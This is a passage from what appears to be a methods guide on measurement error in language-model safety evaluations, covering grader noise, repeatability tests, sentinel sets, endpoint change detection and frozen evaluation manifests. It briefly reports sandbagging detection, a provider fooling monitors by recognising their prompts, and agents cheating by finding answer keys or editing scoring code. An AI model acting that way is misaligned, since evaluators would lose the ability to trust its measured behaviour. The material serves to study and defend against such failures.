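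Comparing two models question by question also reduces noise, because it removes much of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. If two models score around 50% and the analyst treats their results as separate samples, their scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain depends on how similar the models are, so pairing should work well for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Wang's evidence comes mainly from coding and mathematics, where grading leaves less room for disagreement than in safety tests.

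Graders and prompt wording come in with the *Total Evaluation Error* framework, which Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapted from survey research and educational testing. Without its terms for temperature, the formula for the variance of an average score is:

variance = item/N + wording/V + (item × wording)/(N × V) + (item × grader)/(N × M) + (wording × grader)/(V × M) + residual/(N × V × M × R)

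N is the number of items, V the number of prompt wordings, M the number of graders and R the number of repeats. Each numerator is a variance estimated from the pilot. For example, "item × grader" is the variance caused by graders disagreeing about particular items, beyond differences in their general strictness. Adding items shrinks every term with N in the denominator, but not the wording term or the wording × grader term.

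Suppose wording alone moves the team's score by 2 points (one standard deviation), and the errors that shrink with more items total 1 point at 1,000 requests. The total error is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 points. With 10,000 requests, those errors fall to 0.3 points, but the total only falls to 2.0. An analyst who calculates a confidence interval from the items alone would report an error of 0.3 points, when the real error is more than six times as large. In Messing's simulations, ordinary confidence intervals also missed the true value more often as the number of items grew.

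The formula has no separate term for the serving system. Noise that affects each request separately ends up in the residual and shrinks with more items, but adding items does not reduce a shift that affects a whole run, like the change of engine in the experiments by Pape and colleagues.

| Source of error | Shrinks with more items? | What else reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Yes | Pairing the arms item by item |
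| Random sampling of answers | Yes | Repeating each request and averaging |
| Graders disagreeing about particular answers | Yes | Adding graders |
| One grader's general strictness | No | Checking it against human labels |
| Prompt wording | No | Averaging over several wordings |
| Serving noise on separate requests | Yes | Repeating each request and averaging |
| A serving change that shifts a whole run | No | Alternating the two arms' requests within one run |

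The formula also omits differential grader error. Messing acknowledges that the framework does not model interactions between the tested model and the grader, so a team could estimate every term correctly and still report the false 4.5-point rise.

Messing also applied the framework to safety grading. Three language models graded 141 prompt-answer pairs, using five wordings of the grading instructions, three temperatures and eight repeats, which produced 50,760 verdicts. Most pairs received the same verdict every time. Disagreement between graders about particular pairs made up 43.9% of the variance, while the wording of the instructions and the temperature contributed less than 5% each. 95% intervals that ignored these sources contained the true value only 80% of the time. The exact shares depend heavily on the statistical model, and a different model raises the graders' share from 43.9%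 to 87%. The figure for wording is probably too low, because a language model wrote the variants as paraphrases of one another.

To find the largest source of error, Messing suggests using at least 30 items, two wordings and three repeats, which takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. Reliable confidence intervals need more than this, including a second grader on some of the items.

### Two campaigns that ended at the measurement stage

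In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set strict thresholds without running a pilot. They wanted to know whether a language model could predict from another model's partly finished arithmetic whether the final answer would be right. They registered two campaigns in advance, each of which had to pass repeatability tests before it could address the question. Neither passed, so the question went unanswered. The campaigns made 52,988 request attempts in all, but one of the two decisive results rests on 31 groups of solutions and the other on 100 replayed requests.

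In the first campaign, GPT-4o-mini wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The researchers showed a second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, each solution with a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its working, and recorded the probability it gave that the solution was correct. An early version had the model reply "A" or "B", and swapping the meanings of the two letters tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions. The researchers therefore asked every question both ways and averaged the results.

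The probabilities were now very stable. When the researchers repeated a tenth of the measurements, the median change was 0.0067, below the limit of 0.03. But the rankings were unstable, as measured by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they have no relationship. The median correlation was 0.400, and the requirement was at least 0.90.

These two results are compatible because in about 84% of the problems all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, which left nothing to rank. Within each group, the smallest gap between neighbouring scores had a median of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a change of 0.0067 could easily reorder the solutions. Collecting more data would not have helped much. A simulated design with 748,000 calls failed the same test in all 500 trials.

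The second campaign asked the model to rank ten solutions at a time. The researchers sent 100 of these requests at temperature zero, then sent byte-identical copies at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to come back unchanged, but only 78% did. The logs showed no problem, since every request had received a valid reply and the model name and other details returned by the provider had stayed the same.

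Zhu and Zhang first called this "overnight drift", then tested that explanation by sending the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 0.805 between runs on the same day and 0.800 between runs on different days, so the overnight wait had made almost no difference. Without the same-day runs, the original explanation would have looked convincing. A second round over five days gave 0.815 and 0.810, although agreement within one of those days fell to 0.780, while the other four ranged from 0.800 to 0.825.

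Changing provider didn't solve the problem. On the same requests, the median same-day agreement was 0.879 for a DeepSeek model, 0.850 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 0.775 for Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.740 for a Mistral model. These figures measure only repeatability, and the study did not test which of the four judged the arithmetic best.

The researchers also used results from an open model on a private server with batch-invariant kernels. Excluding malformed rankings, 98.7% of rankings matched between runs while the server was otherwise idle, and 89.3% matched with eight other streams of requests running. Disagreement therefore rose 8.4-fold, from 1.28% to 10.75%. Under the stricter rule fixed in advance, which counts malformed rankings as disagreements, agreement fell from 92.8% to 83.0%, so disagreement rose about 2.4-fold from 7.2%.

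Either way, a busy server can produce as much instability as the commercial endpoints showed, at least with this model and setup. This doesn't show that load caused the instability on those endpoints, and Zhu and Zhang do not claim that it did. Even on an idle server, batch-invariant kernels did not give perfect repeats here, although they had produced 1,000 identical answers for Thinking Machines Lab. A team therefore still has to measure repeatability itself, even at the highest of the study's three levels for how firmly an evaluator has fixed the model being tested.

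### Pilot, simulate, then freeze

Zhu and Zhang conclude that nobody should freeze a threshold on a quantity they have never measured. Their replay test shows why. Suppose each ranking has a 0.80 chance of coming back unchanged, and treat the 100 requests as independent. The chance that at least 99 come back unchanged is:

0.80¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.20 × 0.80⁹⁹ ≈ 0.000000005

That is about 5 in a billion. To pass nine times out of ten, a grader would need a true agreement rate of about 99.5%, and none of the four providers came close. The graders were therefore bound to fail the test whether or not they were working normally. The two-day follow-up that exposed the mistake took 1,000 calls and cost about three yuan, well under a dollar.

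Their remedy starts with a pilot that measures the noise and the size of the differences the team hopes to detect. The team then simulates the proposed test many times, both for a measurement that is working normally and for one that has deteriorated. It freezes the threshold only if the normal measurement passes at least 90% of the time and the deteriorated one at most 10%. For the ranking task, a team might treat 80% agreement as normal and 65% as a fault worth catching. If it requires at least 74 of 100 rankings to match, the normal grader passes about 94% of the time and the deteriorated one about 4%.

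The imaginary team can choose a threshold for its main result in the same way. Suppose it plans to announce a rise in harmful compliance if the measured gap exceeds 2.5 points. With 1,000 requests per arm and a measured rate of 12% for the original model, it would announce a rise about 4% of the time when nothing had changed, and about 90% of the time when the true gap in measured rates was 4.5 points. But if the pilot had found that whole runs can shift by 2 points from one day to the next, the team would also need to account for those shifts. Testing the fine-tuned model on a day when scores ran 2 points high would raise the chance of a false announcement to about 37%. To reduce this risk, the team could raise the threshold or, better, alternate the two models' requests within the same run.

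A team can also average repeated results, provided it fixes the number of repeats in advance. Zhu and Zhang simulated combining several rankings of the same solutions into one. Two combined rankings agreed exactly 98% of the time when each drew on five calls, and 99.9% of the time with nine. The simulation was based on one endpoint's noise, so another team would need its own pilot. Repeating a request until the answers agree, or taking a majority vote only after seeing a disappointing result, would defeat the purpose of freezing the test.

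### Is the grader at fault, or the way of reading it?

Comparing full rankings exaggerates small changes. Ten solutions form 45 pairs, and the ranking counts as different if just one pair of neighbours swaps places. Half of the 22 changed rankings in the second campaign contained only one such swap. On the same 100 replays, the top solution stayed the same 95% of the time, and 98.6% of the pairs kept their order. A team could reasonably have used this grader to pick the best solution, but not to get the full order from a single call.

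Zhu and Zhang's rules, set in advance, did not allow a researcher who failed at 78% to switch to the 98.6% figure and call the grader almost perfectly stable. Most safety graders give one verdict per answer, so the 78% figure cannot be carried over to them. Zhu and Zhang recommend choosing a measure that matches the later claim. If 6% of verdicts change on a rerun, an average over 1,000 requests may still be precise enough, but a claim that one particular jailbreak works should not rest on a single verdict.

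Repeatable verdicts can also be wrong. To test for this, Zhu and Zhang built new sets of ten solutions, each with one correct solution and nine containing errors of chosen types and sizes. The model ranked the correct solution above a flawed one in 76% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the size of the error, so it was not just guessing. But the type of error mattered more than its size. For the largest errors of one type, in which a number was off by one, the model preferred the correct solution in only a third of 36 comparisons, which is worse than chance. Zhu and Zhang could find this weakness only because they already knew which solutions were wrong.

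## Building a sentinel set

A sentinel set builds checks against known answers, like Zhu and Zhang's planted errors, into every measurement. The team can keep prompts, stored answers or whole models constant, and that choice determines which faults it can find.

| Fixed material | What the team repeats | What a changed result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Sending them to the endpoint | The served model or its software has changed |
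| Stored answers with human labels | Grading them | The grader has changed |
| Reference models, one known to be safe and one unsafe | The whole evaluation | The evaluation can no longer tell the two apart |

### Stored answers with human labels

In one of the two histories behind the false 4.5-point rise, the provider updated the grader between the two arms. Stored answers can catch this, because any shift in their verdicts beyond the usual rerun noise must come from the grader or the code around it. The team can build the set in six steps:

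1. Take the answers from the evaluation's own domain. Answers saved during the pilot will resemble those in the main experiment in subject, length and format. A set about weapons would reveal little about how the grader handles phishing emails.
2. Include both harmful and harmless answers, with clear and borderline cases of each. A borderline harmless answer might explain how phishing works before declining to help. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, which gives advice on labelling business texts, suggests 60% typical cases, 30% near the boundary and 10% unusual ones, such as very short or very long texts.
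3. Have two people label each answer independently, without seeing the grader's verdict, and a third settle any disagreements.
4. Keep the set out of prompt tuning and calibration. If the team adjusts the grader's instructions until it gets the sentinels right, its score on them no longer shows how it treats other answers.
5. Never edit the set. Even correcting a wrong label breaks the comparison with earlier results, so a correction means issuing a new version with its own date and hash. Grading the old and new versions on the same day provides a link between them.
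6. Decide in advance how large a change will raise the alarm, and what the team will do if it does.

Double labelling matters because "known" answers are sometimes wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives examples from the safety part of RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers. For each harmless question that sounded alarming, GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer and an over-cautious one, and the benchmark labelled the helpful one better. One question was why brown rice cannot speak correct English. In the "better" answer, GPT-4o invented a slang meaning for the phrase, while in the "worse" one it correctly pointed out that the question made no sense. The benchmark assigned the labels based on how the answers were produced, and two people reading them would probably have noticed the mistake.

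Li mixes the stored answers into the grader's normal work, one at a time and at a fixed rate, and compares the scores with a baseline from the first grading of the whole set. This is a sensible design for continuous monitoring, because a single check cannot detect a later update to the grader. For an experiment with two arms, grading the whole set alongside each arm is simpler.

The results show whether the grader has changed, but they don't give its error rate in the experiment, because the set was deliberately built with a higher share of borderline cases than is found in ordinary answers. To estimate how much of the 4.5 points comes from grader error, the team needs human labels on answers drawn from each arm.

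### The test that contained only primes

A dispute about ChatGPT shows why a sentinel set needs examples of both classes. *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, partly by testing whether they could tell if a number was prime. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The test used 500 numbers, and a critique titled *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all of them were prime.

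On a test containing only primes, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither has done any arithmetic. The critique therefore added 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so a model could not identify it by a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime too, and the June version called almost everything composite. This suggests that the default answer had changed and that neither version could do the task.

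Chen and colleagues later revised the paper, adding 500 composites of their own. Their breakdown of right and wrong answers gives these accuracies for GPT-4:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The fall is now 33 points instead of 95. The 84% figure also appears in the version Chen and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2024.

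The revised figures still suggest that the March version had some skill, which seems to contradict the critique. The difference probably comes from the composites, which Chen and colleagues drew at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and about 95% have a factor below 30. The March version may have recognised many of the easy ones and guessed "prime" for the rest. Both classes therefore need hard cases as well as easy ones.

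GPT-4's behavior did change between the March and June versions. Although it was prompted to think step by step, its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Developers who relied on the written reasoning would have had good reason to complain. But a test containing only prime numbers could not distinguish this change from a loss of mathematical ability.

In the same study, GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. The share of opinion-survey questions it answered also fell, from 97.6% to 23.4%, so the model may have become more reluctant to answer in general rather than better at refusing dangerous requests. A sentinel set needs to include harmless requests to tell the two apart.

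### How many stored answers are enough?

Suppose the team's set includes 200 harmless answers. The grader flags 10 of them when it scores the original model's arm and 20 when it scores the fine-tuned model's arm, which matches the fall in specificity from 95% to 90% in the running example. Because the answers are the same both times, the team can see that 12 gained a flag and 2 lost one.

If the grader had not changed, each of these 14 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is:

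2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13 or 14 new flags out of 14 changes, and the doubling accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. An analyst who treated the 10 and 20 flags as coming from separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.06 and might dismiss the change.

With only 50 harmless answers, a shift of similar size might produce three new flags and no reversals. The exact p-value is then 2 × (½)³ = 0.25, too high to raise an alarm. This test can't give a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six changes, because even five in the same direction give 0.0625.

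The team can also calculate how often it would catch the shift. Suppose an update adds a flag to 6% of harmless answers and removes one from 1%. An alarm set at p < 0.05 would catch this about 73% of the time with 200 harmless sentinels, but about 5% of the time with 50. Catching it 90% of the time would take about 300 sentinels.

A team needs fewer harmful sentinels than harmless ones when most of the answers it grades are harmless, because a change in the grader's sensitivity then barely affects the result. A team testing models that comply with most requests would need more harmful sentinels than harmless ones.

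*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends smaller sets, with 30 to 50 items for a yes-or-no label and 100 as a default. It also suggests comparing kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, before and after a change. It advises accepting a shift of less than 0.05, investigating one between 0.05 and 0.10, and stopping if the shift is larger.

Those numbers don't fit together well. With 50 answers divided evenly between harmful and harmless, each verdict that changes from right to wrong lowers kappa by 0.04. Three changes lower it by 0.12 and stop the study, although the exact test gives them a p-value of 0.25. A grader with ordinary rerun noise could easily fail. The advice is a reasonable starting point for labelling company documents, but a safety team should set the sentinel set's size and threshold from its own pilot. A team that repeats the check every week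 also needs an alarm rule designed for repeated checks, since some will fail by chance.

### Small tests from a large study of safety benchmarks

Much smaller sets can be enough when the aim is to compare models instead of catching a small change in a grader. In a study from the UK AI Security Institute and independent researchers, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in all. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the properties of questions and test-takers together. The study used this version:

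probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's level on whatever the benchmark measures, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models just below that difficulty from models just above it. The information an item provides about a model is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe answer. If two items have the same discrimination, one that the model passes half the time provides about five times as much information as one it passes 95% of the time.

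The researchers could estimate the three main traits behind the benchmark scores with three 25-item tests made up of informative items. When a program picked each item based on the previous answers, about ten items were enough to recover the full score on several individual benchmarks, which reduced the testing needed by 97 to 99%.

The researchers also used the items to look for changes in the model behind an endpoint. One check re-estimates the model's level with 40 items and compares it with the earlier estimate. This cannot detect a substitute model with the same level, so another check compares the endpoint's individual answers with stored answers from the claimed model. To test this second check, the researchers collected answers again from 16 endpoints, on 500 items each. They first measured how often an unchanged endpoint's answers differ between runs, the same noise floor that a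 pilot provides.

Easy items are also useful because a model that fails them but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. The researchers used this pattern to look for *sandbagging*, in which a model behaves differently because it is being tested. They prompted models to be extremely cautious, either in one category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared, and the check caught at least 80% of these cases. They set the check to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. Because they induced the behaviour with a prompt, the result may not hold for a model that hides its behaviour more skilfully.

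Three findings matter for anyone choosing sentinel prompts:

- Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77. An endpoint that has become stricter about everything will therefore look safer on a set of purely harmful prompts.
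- The items that look best in a small sample of models are often just lucky. The researchers fitted their formula to half of the models and picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of it. Statistical assumptions that rein in extreme estimates raised this to 68%.
- The items' estimated properties also depend on the grader. One of the three traits, which the study calls contextual harm, rests mainly on AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so the trait may partly reflect the scoring rule.

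### Prompts that reveal a changed endpoint

A team that only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed doesn't need safety questions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sent endpoints the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some providers also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of the top 5 to 20 candidate tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages.

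The monitor collects, say, ten replies before a possible change and ten after. It calculates each token's average log-probability in each group, then averages the size of the differences between the groups. To check whether this average difference is unusually large, it repeatedly splits the 20 replies into two groups at random and recalculates it. If few random splits produce a difference as large as the original, the endpoint has probably changed.

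In tests on five small open models, this method often detected a single step of fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. On one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models whose weights are public. The count is uncertain because nobody outside the providers knows when changes happened. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes; two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these said it makes changes regularly.

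The method also requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. As the Feynman example showed, tiny rounding differences can decide such a tie even at temperature zero. These prompts add noise to an ordinary test, but they are useful for detecting changes because a small change in the model will usually break the tie, and the model will then return the same first token every time.

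To find border inputs, the researchers sent short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced different first tokens. They found at least one for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. Using five such prompts, with 50 baseline replies per prompt and three replies per prompt at each check, they detected changes in test models almost as well as with log-probabilities. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method flagged eight. One was confirmed by the provider's public changelog, which showed that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had been redirected to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another, so a team has to search again for each model.

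Both methods use only a few tokens, whereas comparing whole texts takes thousands of answers. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) had each of five OpenAI models write 2,000 fictional reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets, and could tell the models apart by comparing features such as vocabulary and emotional tone.

The imaginary team should monitor the grader's endpoint as well as those of the two models it is testing. If the grader's provider installs an update between the arms, the team may be able to detect it with a few tokens before grading anything. But an alarm doesn't identify the cause, and a switch to a faster inference engine can trigger one without changing any safety verdicts. The team should treat an alarm as a reason to regrade the stored answers or rerun the safety prompts.

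### Reference models as controls

A team can check whether an evaluation's scores respond to safety at all by running the full evaluation on models whose safety the team already knows.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare models for use in Norwegian public services but had no labelled safety benchmark. They paired standard Qwen3.5 models in three sizes with "abliterated" versions, whose internals had been altered to remove refusal behaviour. The two versions of each model should be about equally capable, so a working evaluation should give the abliterated one a lower safety score.

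The evaluation had eight scenarios about safety and law in Norway. In each, one model played the user over several turns and another graded the conversation from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. Every combination was run ten times. AUROC measured how well the scores separated the standard model from the abliterated one. It is the chance that a random run of the standard model scores higher than a random run of the abliterated one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. With the largest local model as both user and grader, AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. With somewhat smaller models in those roles, it was never below 0.89.

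The researchers also required the tested model to affect the score more than the choice of grader or simulated user did. It did, though those two choices also had substantial effects. Finally, scores had to be stable over repeated runs. For standard models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.9. The researchers conclude that scores settle to within about one point.

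That overstates the stability, because the ten-run average includes the nine runs it is compared with. Ten unrelated random scores would show the same drop, from 8.3 to about 0.9. If the runs vary as much as the 8.3 figure implies, the ten-run average has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. This is small enough to distinguish a standard model from an abliterated one, but too large to separate two candidates that differ by a few points.

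Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that passing this kind of test does not make an evaluation accurate. A grader can rank two very different models correctly and still miss many serious failures. The smallest grader in the study gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the cases that a frontier model had rated critical or high in severity, compared with about 10% for the two larger local graders.

The imaginary team is looking for a much smaller effect than the removal of all refusals, so it should add a finer control. It could take 1,000 stored answers that people have labelled, 100 of them harmful, and replace 45 of the harmless ones with harmful answers from an abliterated model. The true harmful rate then rises by 4.5 points. If the grader has 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity on both the original and altered sets, the measured rate should rise by about 3.2 points. If the measured rate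 doesn't rise, or rises by 8 points, the team needs to find the fault before it compares the real models.

### What frozen items cannot catch

A stored set can reveal that the 4.5-point rise is false if the grader became stricter between arms, but not if the grader stayed the same and the fine-tuned model changed how it words its refusals. In the second case, the grader still flags about 10 of the 200 harmless sentinels because neither it nor the stored answers have changed.

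Making the stored set larger would not help. The team could add answers in the new style after seeing them, but that would create a new version of the set, and the next fine-tuned model might have a different style. To find this fault, people have to label answers from both arms.

Sentinels can also leak into training data. Dima and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that many models have already been trained on common benchmarks, so a team should not just copy its sentinels from one. A grader that has learned the stored answers may continue to grade them correctly while its verdicts on new answers change. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could also deliberately defeat a monitor by recognising its prompts and returning consistent replies to those alone, although they expect the damage to the provider's reputation to deter this.

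Publishing the sentinel set's hash lets outsiders check later that nobody has edited it. Keeping the set itself private helps prevent leaks, but if a company serves the grader, every check sends that company the items. The team can hold back a reserve of labelled answers and grade some of them occasionally. If the grader does clearly better on the regular items than on comparable new ones from the reserve, the regular items may have leaked. A reserve item is no longer new once the grader has seen it, so the team has to keep adding more.

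## Writing and freezing the evaluation manifest

A sentinel set can show that a measurement changed partway through an experiment, but not what the team originally meant to measure or whether it picked its scoring rules after seeing which ones gave an interesting result. The frozen manifest shows both. Its setup section lists every file and setting the run depends on, and its analysis plan states how the team will draw a conclusion from the results. The team writes both parts after the pilot, because it needs to know its noise floor first, and freezes them before the main run.

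### What the setup lists

A good manifest lets another team repeat the run from the listed files without having to ask questions. For the imaginary team's experiment, a short version might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Items | `requests_v3.jsonl`, 1,000 requests, SHA-256 9f2c… |
| Templates | Chat template, SHA-256 41be…; system prompt, SHA-256 c07a… |
| Tested models | Original: the provider's dated snapshot. Fine-tuned: ID of the training job. Hash of the weights: not available |
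| Decoding | Temperature 0, one answer per request |
| Token limits | 2,048 for an answer, 16 for a verdict; log why each reply stopped |
| Tools | None |
| Parser and grader code | SHA-256 e83d… |
| Grader | Dated snapshot, temperature 0, instructions SHA-256 5d19…; receives the full answer |
| Sentinel set | Version 1, 300 harmless and 100 harmful stored answers, SHA-256 b640…; graded before, halfway through and after the main answers |
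| Run order | Send each request to both models back to back, in an order drawn with seed 1187; grade both arms' answers in one shuffled queue |
| Retries | At most two, only after a network error or an empty reply; log every attempt |
| Software | Packaged copy of the whole software environment, SHA-256 77f1… |

Shuffling the queue guards against one of the two possible causes of the false 4.5-point rise. If the provider updates the grader during the run, the stricter version grades roughly equal numbers of answers from each arm, so it raises both scores instead of only one.

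A careless retry rule can distort a score too. Suppose the software treats a refusal as a failed reply and makes up to three attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that complies with 10% of requests would appear to comply with 27% (1 − 0.9³). The manifest should also limit the total number of requests. Zhu and Zhang planned 3,312 calls for one campaign and capped it at 3,632. Their program counted each attempt before sending it, so retries and network failures could not push the run over the cap.

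An endpoint may not apply the settings it receives. When Zhu and Zhang tested each provider's settings, the results contradicted the documentation four times. In one case a limit on answer length, documented as a hard cap, let through 39 times as many tokens because the model's reasoning mode was on by default. One provider accepted only a temperature of 0.6. The team should send a few test requests before freezing the manifest, and record whether the endpoint accepted, rejected or ignored each setting.

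The manifest can also specify a fallback in advance. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared older and newer versions of language-model graders. Before testing two hosted OpenAI models, they decided that if the endpoint rejected a sampling setting, they would drop it for both models. The endpoint did reject two settings, including temperature.

Some entries cannot be filled in, such as the hash of weights on someone else's server. Zhu and Zhang offer a 24-item checklist for reports and advise writing "unmeasured" where a team has no answer, since that is also useful information. They say ordinary logging can supply eight of the items, including the model name that the endpoint returned with each reply. Seven need a pilot, including the noise floor. The other nine require only careful writing, such as listing every excluded run with the reason.

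### What a hash and a timestamp can show

The hashes in the sample come from SHA-256, a widely used function that produces hashes of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as an existing one. Because the manifest lists the hash of every file, a single hash of the manifest covers them all. A reviewer who receives that hash before the run can check afterwards that no file has changed.

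This protects only what the team hashed. Nineteen of Zhu and Zhang's early runs read configuration files outside the run's own folder, and those files later changed. Nobody can now recover the exact settings, so Zhu and Zhang treat those runs as exploratory evidence at most. In a later run, the hash covered each request as the researchers' program passed it to a software library, but the library then sent the request without its instruction to turn off the model's reasoning. All 100 replies hit the token limit without producing a valid ranking.

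A hash also doesn't show when a file existed, since a team could write its plan after the run and hash it then. Dates from the team's own computer, including those on Git commits, don't prove it either, because the team can set them to anything. A team can show that the manifest existed by a certain date by getting a timestamp from somebody with no stake in the result, such as a public registry, a timestamping service or a journal editor.

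A timestamped manifest may still be wrong, because a file full of mislabelled items has a valid hash. The team might also have timestamped ten plans and revealed only the one that worked, although this is harder with a registry that makes every entry public.

A timestamp also doesn't show that nobody had seen results before the freeze. Zhu and Zhang disclose that in their second campaign they froze the plan for the calibration stage when two results from the development stage were already in, so they never describe the campaign as fully fixed in advance. The imaginary team can avoid this doubt by getting its timestamp before it trains the fine-tuned model, since nobody can have seen the answers of a model that doesn't exist yet. It would add the model's ID later as a dated amendment. It can still run the pilot before the freeze because the pilot needs only the original model.

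Finally, readers need evidence that the run followed the manifest. Zhu and Zhang's program made a log entry before and after every attempt, recording the full request, the unedited reply, hashes of both and the time. An interrupted run could resume only if its log exactly matched the beginning of the frozen plan. They keep the files of raw replies private but publish their hashes, so anyone who later gets access can check that the files are the originals.

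### Why a name does not freeze a hosted model

The entry for the tested models is the weakest in the sample manifest, because the team can't inspect or hash the weights on a provider's servers. Zhu and Zhang propose that every evaluation report its level of *snapshot identity*, meaning how firmly the evaluator has fixed the model.

| Level | What the evaluator has fixed | What the evaluator can claim |
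|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's name | How the endpoint behaved during the run |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment ID that the provider has pinned | That the weights stayed the same, but not that the behaviour did |
| L2 | Weights on the evaluator's own hardware, with their hash, the software version, the type of processor and settings for repeatable output | Much more repeatable behaviour on a quiet server, once the evaluator has checked it |

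L1 may not be enough, although many careful researchers work at that level and assume it is. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Zhu and Zhang cite, the weights behind a given model ID stay fixed, but changes to the serving infrastructure can cause "minor differences in observable behavior". The line between L0 and L1 can also be hard to draw, because a date in a model's name is only as reliable as the provider's promise about what it means. The name of the study's main grader included a date, yet the researchers class both of their campaigns as L0.

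Some providers return a "system fingerprint" with each reply, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Zhu and Zhang found that it could not stand in for a frozen model:

- Mistral's and Qwen's endpoints returned no fingerprint.
- OpenAI's returned 19 different values during one day's tests. Rankings with the same fingerprint agreed 85.4% of the time, slightly less than the 88.4% for rankings with different fingerprints.
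- DeepSeek's stayed constant and even included a build and a date, but about 12% of the rankings still changed between runs.

L2 gives an evaluator much more control, although it did not produce perfect repeats either. It is also easy to omit a detail at this level. In their own L2 test, the researchers recorded the hash of the weights, the serving software and the type of graphics card, but not the driver version.

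Zhang and Yang used this distinction to decide how much to rely on each result. They ran their main comparisons on open models, which they identified by the exact revision of the weights. They also tested pairs of hosted models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, but they describe those results without counting them among the main tests, because a provider can change how it serves a model without telling anyone.

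The imaginary team is at L1 for both tested models and for the grader, so its result applies to those snapshots on the dates of the run. Sending each request to both models back to back helps protect the comparison, since a change that affects both endpoints will mostly cancel out. The team should also save every answer, because providers retire models, and once the fine-tuned model is gone, only the saved answers can be rechecked.

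### The analysis plan

The same graded answers can support different conclusions, depending on choices the team makes when analysing them. An analysis plan fixes those choices before anyone can tell which ones favour the team.

The imaginary team's *primary outcome*, the result that decides its main claim, is the harmful rate of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original. The team excludes a request only if either endpoint returns nothing after two retries, and the exclusion applies to both arms. A refusal counts as harmless. Messages from the provider's content filter need a separate rule, because they are evidence about the product's safety but not about the model behind it.

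The way a team scores unreadable answers can change the result considerably, even when there are few of them. Suppose the parser fails on 10 of the original model's answers and 40 of the fine-tuned model's. Counting them all as harmful adds 3 points to the difference, which is two-thirds of the effect the team reported. A similar choice changed one model's loss by 4 points in Gringras's scaffolding study. In the plan, the team should choose one scoring rule for the main result and commit to also reporting the result under the alternative rule.

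Evaluations of agents, which carry out tasks with tools, also need a rule for how to count cheating. An agent may find the answer key or edit the program that scores it. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

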